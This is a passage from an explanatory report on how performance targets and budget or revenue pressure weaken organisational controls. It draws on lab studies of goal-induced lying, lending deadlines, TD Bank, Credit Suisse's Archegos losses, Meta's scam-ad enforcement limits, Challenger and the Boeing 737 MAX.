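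The students then checked their own work with Scrabble dictionaries and marked on a separate sheet whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The researchers left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into different sealed boxes. Those in the paid group also took their earnings from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills. But each student had received a unique set of letters in an extra final round, which let the researchers match workbooks to answer sheets without knowing whose they were.

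| | Told to do their best | Goal only | Goal and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who made at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims of nine words after making eight | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

In both groups with a goal, students falsely claimed success significantly more often than they falsely reported failure. Carelessness cannot explain this difference, because a careless student would make both errors about equally often. That was roughly true of the students who were told to do their best.

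Students were more likely to lie about missing a goal when they had come close to it. Those who sometimes lied about missing it and sometimes admitted it averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted failure. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people find a small lie easier to justify to themselves and a narrow failure harder to admit.

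The role of money is less clear. The paid group made more false claims than the group with only a goal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of an unpaid goal is also uncertain, because it was significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The evidence is much stronger when the two goal groups are combined.

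Students in the paid group could have pocketed the whole envelope, but only one took money for a round without also claiming to have reached the goal, and that student took a single dollar. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the false claim itself helps people justify taking the money. A false sales report may likewise help a banker justify taking unearned money, even if the banker would never take cash from a drawer.

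Even so, about 70% of the paid group never made a false claim, although doing so seemed completely safe. The worked example therefore describes a temptation that many people will resist. The experiment also involved only a few dollars, and no one's job was at risk. Schweitzer and colleagues add that goals may not increase dishonesty where other people can see the results and hold employees to account, and that goals people set for themselves may have a different effect.

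### Deadlines in sales and lending

People who break rules at work rarely record it, so field researchers look for signs of it around deadlines. If an employee's pay depends on meeting a target by the last day of the month, she may make different decisions that day than she would a week later.

Salespeople for large business software systems typically earn commission at rates that rise with their sales. Kwak, who worked at two companies in the industry, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014) that the commission plan is just about the most important thing to a salesperson. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical quarterly scale of 5% for sales of $500,000, 8% for $1 million and up to 25% for $8 million.

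Suppose the commission rate applies to everything sold in the quarter, and a saleswoman has two deals worth $600,000 each. She earns $60,000 if they close in different quarters and $96,000 if they close in the same one. If she has to cut the price of the second deal by 10% to close it sooner, she still earns $91,200. Her employer loses $60,000 in revenue and pays her $31,200 more than if the deals had closed in different quarters.

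Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to much lower prices in the quarters when they stood to gain from closing a deal, which cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. These salespeople were gaming the commission plan, but Larkin does not show that they broke any rule.

Targets can also distort the judgment of sales managers, who often have quotas of their own. A manager who is close to meeting a quota has a reason to keep a weak seller for the few extra sales. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, studied 244 firms and estimated that this motive explained 13–15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

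Evidence from banks bears more directly on the erosion of controls, because loan officers both sell loans and decide who qualifies for them. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers’ decisions*, tracked the daily output of mortgage officers who had a minimum monthly quota at an American commercial bank. The officers made many more loans towards the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving some marginal ones. Borrowers who got their loans on the last working day of the month were also more likely to fall behind on their payments.

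The study, which gave evidence that quotas could worsen lending, was on the programme of the FDIC's *11th Annual Bank Research Conference* (2011), five years before the settlement over the false accounts. Tzioumis was then an economist at the OCC, which supervised Wells Fargo.

A change in pay is a better test than a comparison of loans by date, because borrowers who take out loans on the last day of the month may differ from other borrowers. In 2004, a bank that had paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary for many years began an experiment with pay that depended on the loans they made. Agarwal and Ben-David found that when a loan was more profitable for the officer, the bank was more likely to make it and the borrower was more likely to default. The multitask model predicts this result when a bank rewards the number of loans but does not measure their quality.

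The rush at the end of the month also happens outside America. Cao, Fisman and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Target setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending* that loan targets at two Chinese banks raised daily lending by 95% in the last five days of the month.

However, when a deadline weakens a check, the harm depends on how good the check was. In *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu used confidential records of US mortgages and found that about half of all loans were made in the final week of the month, although applications arrived evenly. At the start of the month, lenders approved Black applicants less often than others, and the applicants' circumstances left 2.4 percentage points of the gap unexplained. By the end of the month, this unexplained gap had disappeared. Black borrowers who got their loans in the last week were also relatively less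 likely to default, so the deadline seems to have led lenders to approve sound applicants whom they would have refused earlier.

These studies show that people change their decisions to reach a threshold, often at their employer's expense. None of them observed forgery, so the claim that targets also lead to fraud relies on the laboratory experiment and on cases such as Wells Fargo.

### The dispute over goal-setting

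Drawing on the laboratory findings, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that managers in general rely too much on specific, challenging goals and that the side effects are systematic. They accepted that hundreds of studies had found that such goals improve performance.

The warning was aimed at goal-setting theory, which was influential. Its leading proponents, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, had reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990 and suggested that goal-setting might be managers' most effective tool. In 2009 they replied to the critics, accusing them of poor scholarship and of relying on anecdotes. The critics responded with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

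The complaint about anecdotes is partly justified. Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often goals cause misconduct, because nobody counts the companies that set hard goals and had no scandal. But the many older studies do not settle whether goals make people dishonest, because most measured only performance. In earlier word-making experiments, for instance, participants did not check their own work, so they had no opportunity to lie about it.

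The dispute leaves intact the narrower claim that hard goals usually improve performance but can also increase false reporting when people fall just short and nobody checks their results. How often this happens in ordinary workplaces is unknown. The 2004 experiment cannot show whether the gains outweigh the dishonesty, because its goals did not significantly raise the number of valid words. The researchers thought the one-minute limit left too little room for extra effort.

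### What makes a target dangerous

Targets are more dangerous when people cannot meet them honestly. At Wells Fargo, for example, leaders expected half the regions to miss their goals. Public bodies can make the same mistake without a profit motive. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) cites the Veterans Health Administration, where leaders had an ambitious goal for waiting lists and created a fake list that met it.

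The laboratory evidence on this point is mixed, since the students who fell furthest short were the least likely to lie. Bank staff, however, can cover a large shortfall with many small lies, one account at a time, which the students could not do. Setting high goals repeatedly may also matter. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) compared high, low, rising and falling goals over several rounds of a laboratory experiment. It argues that a series of high goals wears down self-control and so leads to cheating. Wells Fargo's Arizona region set goals in much this way when it extended its January campaign through the rest of the year.

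The evidence that targets lead people to break rules is strongest for targets with a sharp threshold. When a bonus or a job depends on reaching a fixed number of sales, the sale that reaches it can be worth more than all the others together, whereas under a commission that rises steadily, the last sale of the month is worth about as much as the first. Managers of listed companies can face a similar threshold in quarterly earnings forecasts, and staff at AI developers can face one in launch dates.

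The threat of dismissal has a large effect in the worked example, but none of these experiments put anyone's job at risk. The closest test used the threat of losing money. A car manufacturer paid its dealers large monthly bonuses for exceeding separate targets for two groups of cars. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive the bonus either afterwards, as usual, or in advance, on condition that they returned it if they missed the target. The threat of losing the money had harmful effects, apparently partly because it encouraged gaming. The estimates are imprecise, however, and a dealership losing a bonus is much less serious than an employee losing a salary.

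Finally, targets are dangerous when they measure output but not quality. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car repair shops, where customers could not easily tell whether a repair was necessary. According to Schweitzer and colleagues, California regulators found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90% of the time, and Sears's chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which mistakes occurred.

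Measuring quality as well as volume can help. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a large international bank that rewarded its loan officers for volume but penalised them for loans that performed badly. Officers at risk of losing their bonuses looked for more new business but also monitored their existing loans more closely. A quality measure fails if staff can fake it, as Wells Fargo's bankers could with simulated funding.

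## How does a compliance function lose its money and authority?

Commercial pressure also affects the people who do the checking, such as those who measure the quality of a bank's loans, but it rarely takes the form of an order to stop. At TD Bank, the pressure came through the annual budget. At Credit Suisse, risk staff kept their titles and reports but gave way to colleagues who wanted to keep a client. At Meta, managers limited how much revenue the company could lose by acting against suspicious advertisers, according to internal documents seen by Reuters.

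### A budget that could not grow

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, belongs to Toronto-Dominion of Canada. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included failing to maintain a lawful anti-money-laundering programme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. The bank also accepted as true the department's *Statement Of Facts*, which covers January 2014 to October 2023. The statement is therefore an admission, though a bank negotiating a plea has little reason to dispute prosecutors' account of its motives.

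US law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them to the Treasury. Large banks use software that compares transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios. One scenario might pick out businesses that deposit unusually large amounts of cash. Each match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews before the bank decides whether to file a report. Reviewing alerts costs money, so a bank can save by running fewer scenarios or setting them to flag fewer transactions.

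TD's senior executives expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm". When a department's work is growing, a flat budget is effectively a cut. TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote to the executive responsible for his budget about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the US budget stayed essentially flat. He and the head of the US programme both presented keeping costs flat as an achievement in their self-assessments.

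In August 2019, managers looking for savings postponed a project to develop new scenarios, partly because it would take "a lot of work effort". The bank never completed it. From 2014 to late 2022 it added no scenarios and removed at least nine. When it began to offer Zelle, a service for payments between individuals, it had no scenario designed for such payments. In 2020 it added Zelle to two scenarios for wire transfers, which flagged deposits above $10,000 or transfers above $9,000 within five days. Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days, so the scenarios could catch almost nothing.

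Staff shortages did similar damage. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of requests a year to close customers' accounts. Between 2018 and 2021 a closure took nearly four months on average, and customers the bank had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion in the meantime. The team that received branches' reports of unusual activity was also understaffed. In August 2020 it began telling branches to stop reporting certain customers they had already reported, and several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the activity. Some of these customers belonged to the network of Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through TD and gave its employees gift cards worth over $57,000.

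From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of transactions by number, or 74% by value, about $18.3 trillion in total. It left out domestic automated clearing house payments, most cheques and transfers between TD accounts. Much of this money was low-risk. Prosecutors traced at least $671 million in suspected criminal money to particular laundering networks.

TD had restricted its monitoring since 2008 and had adopted the main exclusions by about 2011, before the period that the plea covers, so the flat budget did not create this gap. Budget pressure better explains why the gap stayed open. After a risk assessment in 2012, staff proposed monitoring domestic electronic payments, and an executive turned them down. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020, without success.

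The effect of one missing control is easier to estimate. In 2011, TD switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but did not do so until late 2022. In the meantime, a supposed jewellery business paid more than $122 million in cash into one account, and the system produced no alerts. The Department of Justice calculated that the old scenario would have produced about 161.

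TD's executives also wanted to avoid inconveniencing customers. In 2019, its analysts found that criminals were paying money into American accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. They recommended training for branches, an investigation of possible insiders and a review of the rules for opening accounts. Managers discussed changes to branch policy but abandoned them because they would affect the "customer experience" and require extra staff. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. Five branch employees had been helping the launderers, and TD identified none of them until police arrested the first in October 2023.

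TD agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million. Penalties from its regulators brought the total to about $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*.

### Risk staff without standing

Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two largest banks, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Bill Hwang's private investment firm Archegos, could not pay what it owed. The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) found that the bank's systems had identified the danger, but the people who saw the results had failed to act on them. It found no fraud by staff and no shortage of control systems.

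Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which Credit Suisse paid it any gains on the shares and it paid the bank for any losses. Archegos deposited margin as security, and if the shares fell sharply and it could not pay, the bank would bear any loss beyond that deposit. In 2019 Archegos asked for better terms, saying that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so a $7.5 million deposit on a $100 million position would cover only 3.75% of the position if the shares doubled in value.

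Two groups at Credit Suisse monitored its client Archegos. Prime Services Risk belonged to the business that served hedge funds and, like the risk officers in Wells Fargo's divisions, answered to the people it checked. The credit risk department was independent of the business and set the limits. Under one limit, the bank's potential loss on Archegos, after deducting margin, was not supposed to exceed $250 million in a simulated crash in which share prices fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones.

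The simulated loss reached $604 million in mid-July 2020 and $828 million a week later. The credit risk analyst who covered Archegos asked Prime Services Risk how it planned to bring the figure down. Prime Services Risk suggested charging more margin as the portfolio became more one-sided. The analyst's department called this sensible on 10 August and asked whether it could go ahead, but apparently received no answer. On 25 August the department insisted that Archegos should not add to its largest bets at the existing margin.

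The head of Prime Services Risk then asked for a milder test, in which share prices fell by 20% in developed markets and 30% in emerging ones. He argued that Archegos held large, easily traded companies and that the bank could end the swaps at a day's notice. The credit risk department agreed, but under the new test the simulated loss on 1 September was still nearly twice the limit. On 9 September, while the two groups were discussing higher margins, the business renewed $78 million of Archegos's swaps for two years at the old margin of 7.5%.

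The matter reached a committee of senior managers on 29 September. Credit Suisse had set up the committee after another hedge fund, Malachite, collapsed in March 2020 and cost the bank $214 million. The bank had earned only $6.85 million from Malachite in six years, and the committee was meant to spot clients whose revenue did not justify their risk. Archegos was an obvious candidate, since it had brought in $9.7 million so far that year, about 1% of the simulated loss at the end of August.

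The head of Prime Services Risk told the committee that the two groups had already agreed on remedies. The committee asked the credit risk department to report any changes and decided to return to Archegos at "a future meeting". It set no deadline for ending the breach, and one member later said the committee had no "teeth". It next discussed Archegos on 8 March 2021, less than three weeks before the default.

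Inexperience helps to explain this outcome. The head of Prime Services Risk had never worked in a risk role before he took the job in February 2020, after his predecessor died in an accident. He had spent 13 years in sales and marketing, including several managing the Archegos account. Departures had left few experienced colleagues to guide him, a process one witness called "juniorization". The team's analyst for Archegos covered about 100 clients. In September 2020 the credit risk analyst wrote to his supervisor that the New York team was not "adequately staffed to be reliable" and that everyone he trusted to stand up to the sales staff had gone.

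However, the bank had agreed to the low margin in 2019, before the new head took over. The credit risk department was independent and had an analyst who understood the danger, but his superiors gave him little support and adopted the business's reasoning. In October 2020 they warned that a sudden rise in margin could irreversibly damage the client relationship. In January 2021 the department lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended a higher limit, and the limit on simulated losses rose from $250 million to $500 million.

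In February 2021, the department finally suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion more margin. The business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Archegos provided $500 million. In March, the department and the business both approved paying Archegos $2.4 billion in spare collateral, days before it defaulted.

Lack of money mattered less than lack of authority. In September 2020, technology staff proposed a system upgrade, estimated at $150,000, that would have let the bank recalculate margin as share prices rose. The business never funded it. But the upgrade alone would not have prevented the loss, because Archegos would still have had to accept the new terms. The bank already had the right to demand more margin at three days' notice but did not use it.

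The investigators found no evidence that anyone on the committee warned higher-ranking executives or the board. *Risk.net*'s *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* notes that US rules require the board or chief executive of a swap dealer to review quarterly reports on its risks, but that the investigators did not discuss who had reviewed them. Credit Suisse accepted the findings in its *Response to the Paul Weiss report* (2021). It ousted nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*.

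### A ceiling on lost revenue

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so when its enforcement staff remove a fraudulent advertiser, they also remove a customer. In November 2025, Reuters described internal documents on how Meta handled this conflict, and it published further articles in December. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the articles in full. Meta says the documents "present a selective view", and the evidence is weaker than an admission in court or the findings of an inquiry with full access to a company's records.

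Meta's team for vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to a document from February of that year. Reuters put this at about $135 million out of $90 billion. The allowance also had to cover revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake. Meta earned an estimated $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, according to a November 2024 document. The allowance was about 4% of that sum. Meta replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was "not a hard limit". If so, it may have restricted the team less than it appears to, though the manager in charge wrote of "specific revenue guardrails".

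The documents also say that Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. A company that chose this threshold purely by weighing the two possible mistakes would be treating the loss of one honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as keeping one fraudulent advertiser (95 divided by 5). Suspected advertisers below the threshold paid more to win Meta's advertising auctions, which discouraged fraud but also brought in extra money from those who stayed. Meta said the higher prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that its tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

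Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying that many of the advertisements counted were legitimate, but did not provide a corrected one. It also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. These figures are compatible with a revenue limit, because a team can remove many advertisements while leaving up those that bring in the most revenue.

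The clearest sign that Meta's enforcement staff lacked authority comes from China, where businesses can buy advertisements aimed at users abroad. In 2024, a special team cut prohibited advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. One document linked the decision to "follow-up from Zuck", the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

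In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 accounts that had generated $28 million in prohibited advertisements in a month. Most of the spending came through agencies with special protection from Meta's automatic removals. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth only $2.8 million a month, and still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object. Meta said these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

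Meta had told investors that action against illicit advertising reduced its revenue. An internal ceiling goes further than accepting and disclosing a risk, because it makes the control staff's power depend on the income from the activity they are supposed to stop.

### Do banks with stronger risk functions lose less?

The cases of TD Bank, Credit Suisse and Meta cannot show how often a weak control function leads to losses. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) covers large listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), whether or not they had suffered a scandal.

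They collected details of each company's risk function from its public filings and combined them into an index. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and one of the company's five best-paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. The index also included the banking experience of the risk committee's directors and how often the committee met. Pay indicates standing, and a risk officer who earns a small fraction of what the head of trading earns will probably struggle to overrule him.

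Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also had lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

Measuring the index a year earlier makes it less likely that the losses changed the risk function. Comparing each company with itself over time also controls for fixed differences between companies, such as a long tradition of caution. Neither step accounts for a new chief executive who dislikes risk, promotes the chief risk officer and tells the bank to stop making dangerous loans. The risk officer's standing would rise and losses would fall, even if the officer had done nothing. Some banks may also strengthen their risk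 functions because they plan to take more risk, which would make the functions look less effective than they are. The study supports a causal link but does not prove one, because chief risk officers were not assigned to banks at random.

The index also doesn't measure whether anyone listened to the risk staff. Credit Suisse's investment bank had a chief risk officer, who co-chaired the committee that set no deadline for Archegos. The study measured financial losses, so it provides little evidence about money laundering or fraudulent advertising, where customers and the public bear much of the harm.

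### Why the saving comes before the cost

A hypothetical bank can save $10 million a year by cutting its compliance staff, but the cut raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion penalty from 1% to 3%. The extra risk costs an average of $20 million a year, twice the saving. Yet an executive who makes the cut and stays for five years has an 86% chance of seeing no penalty, compared with 95% without the cut. Five years without a penalty is the most likely outcome either way, but after the cut the executive can also point to $50 million in savings.

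Managers can also measure one side of the bargain more easily than the other. The $10 million appears in next year's budget, while the extra 2% is a matter of judgment and isn't recorded anywhere. Executives at TD who kept costs flat could cite that achievement in their own appraisals. The bank's guilty plea came more than ten years after the start of the period it covers.

Cutting a detection system also removes some of the evidence that the cut was a mistake. When TD removed scenarios, it had fewer alerts to review and fewer signs of laundering to report. A manager who looked only at the number of alerts could have concluded that the risk had fallen. This does not happen with every control. Credit Suisse's reports continued to show the breach every week.

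A firm can draw the wrong lesson from an earlier penalty if it was small. In 2013 TD paid $37.5 million for failing to report suspicious activity connected with a fraudulent investment scheme, about an eightieth of what it paid in 2024. Credit Suisse lost $214 million on Malachite only months before the Archegos breaches became persistent. It drew the right conclusions about margin and about limits being ignored, but still treated the possible loss of Archegos's business as the more urgent danger. It went on to lose $5.5 billion on Archegos, about 350 years of revenue from that client at the 2018 rate, the highest of the three years that the committee considered.

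Delay and uncertainty matter less in Meta's case, if the documents are accurate. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, but according to one document, its revenue from the riskiest scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The company could therefore expect the penalty and still profit, because most of the losses fell on the people the advertisers defrauded.

Taiwan changed this calculation by making the cost large and immediate. According to the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished, Taiwan's regulators told Meta in 2024 to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In Meta's tests, verification quickly reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the markets that required it. But Meta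 recovered much of the lost revenue because its software showed the blocked advertisements to users in other countries instead.

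## Why do warnings fail to reach the people who could act?

Credit Suisse's risk reports showed the Archegos breach every week, and Wells Fargo had the dismissal figures on file long before its board saw them. At both banks, the people who had the warning could not act on it. Managers sometimes hide bad news, but warnings also get lost unintentionally, because siloed leadership keeps information inside one unit or people gradually stop seeing it as a warning.

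Suppose an engineer's concern has to pass through four managers before it reaches someone who can stop a product. Each manager hears more than she can repeat, so she passes on the 70% that seems most important. If the four choose independently, the concern has a 24% chance of reaching that person (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though no manager has concealed anything. The chance is lower when leadership is siloed, because the concern can then only go up through the head of the unit that has the problem.

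### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold weather.

The official inquiry and the press settled on a simple explanation: NASA managers had a schedule and a budget to keep, so they knowingly overrode the engineers. Some social scientists preferred groupthink, the tendency of a close group to put harmony first, according to Discover's *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent ten years studying the decision, and Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, rejected the story of managers who knew better. She traced the decision back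 through years of earlier flights, in which the same sequence kept recurring:

1. Engineers examined the boosters after a flight and found that hot gas had damaged an O-ring, which the design did not allow for.
2. They looked for the cause and made a repair. One was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal.
3. The damage came back, but so did the shuttle. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk.
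4. The next review started from the new standard, so similar damage no longer seemed alarming.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because no disaster has followed. The engineers documented the damage openly, and nobody had to break a rule for this to happen.

A safe return is weak evidence that a design is safe. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without disaster before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

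The successful flights also shifted the burden of proof. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how pressure from a slipping launch schedule reversed it. NASA had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had too little data about cold weather to show this, though under the original rule that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

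The wording of the warning also became weaker. NASA had great faith that a second O-ring would hold if the first failed. Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, says this faith helped turn a ban on launches below 53°F into the statement that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". A manager can check a 53°F limit against the weather forecast, but the new wording gave no temperature below which a launch should be stopped.

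Vaughan's other main concept is structural secrecy, the way division of labour and hierarchy keep information from decision-makers without anyone intending it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) notes that some people at NASA and its contractors knew an O-ring could fail in this way, but information passed poorly between the many teams and especially poorly up the hierarchy.

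NASA is a public agency with no shareholders, yet it had a tight launch schedule and faced political and budgetary pressure. Vaughan wrote that compromises between cost, schedule and safety were "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike" (quoted by the study guide publisher SuperSummary). Deadlines and tight budgets can therefore erode safety even without a profit motive. NASA repeated the mistake despite the publicity after 1986. In the preface to a later edition, Vaughan (2015) discusses how a similar decision-making process led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

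### A safety boundary that nobody can see

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model of drift in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured everyday work as a point moving inside three boundaries. If the point crosses one, the organisation can no longer cover its costs; if it crosses another, staff have more work than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, accidents happen.

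Managers look for savings, which moves working practice away from the cost boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both tend to move it closer to the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort, so the drift continues unless something counteracts it.

Managers can see from the accounts when costs are nearing their limit, and staff know when they are exhausted. Nobody has a similar measure of how close the organisation is to an accident, and people may discover the limit of safe operation only after crossing it.

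Extra layers of protection can make the safety boundary harder to see. Suppose an airline's mechanics make ten dangerous mistakes a year, and each of three independent inspections catches 90% of the mistakes that reach it. On average, one mistake gets through every 100 years. If the airline drops one inspection to save time, one gets through every ten years, and if it drops another, one gets through every year. As with a cut in compliance staff, the saving would probably appear long before any harm did.

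The danger may also come from a combination of several people's decisions. Rasmussen's example was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after it sailed with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and none of them could easily see the combined effect.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could do more than temporarily hold back the drift toward unsafe practice. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and teach people to work near it. His model is conceptual, and nobody can plot where a real company stands on it, so it is hard to disprove.

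### Why Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how this happened. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen interviews. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes, which readers can judge separately from the staff's conclusions.

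In December 2010, Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, which it said would use up to 15% less fuel than earlier aircraft. Boeing's head of commercial aircraft, James Albaugh, told staff the next month that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably develop a new small aircraft instead. In the spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, reportedly warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

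Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots in flight simulators. Boeing therefore set a design objective that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million on every aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so that requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. A single feature that the FAA thought needed simulator practice could trigger the entire discount.

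The training objective influenced the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on its sensors. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. The schedule was also tight, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. To save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from the testing of the aircraft's electronics in 2012.

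### How the flight-control software gained power

The new engines were larger and were mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. In both crashes, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

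Boeing staff had raised most of the relevant questions years earlier:

| Date | Warning or question | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA |
| December 2015 | An employee asked if the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still dependent on one sensor |
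| June 2016 | An employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty | A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked if repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, though he saw that a pilot could end up fighting the software |

FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds.

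On 30 March 2016, two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the change.

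Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had depended on advice from engineers he did not supervise. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. Teal had an interest in appearing uninformed, but if his account is true, it is a clear case of structural secrecy, because other people at Boeing knew all three facts and the information did not reach him.

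Past success also reassured people, as it had at NASA. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing told regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was enough to show it was safe, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways.

### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

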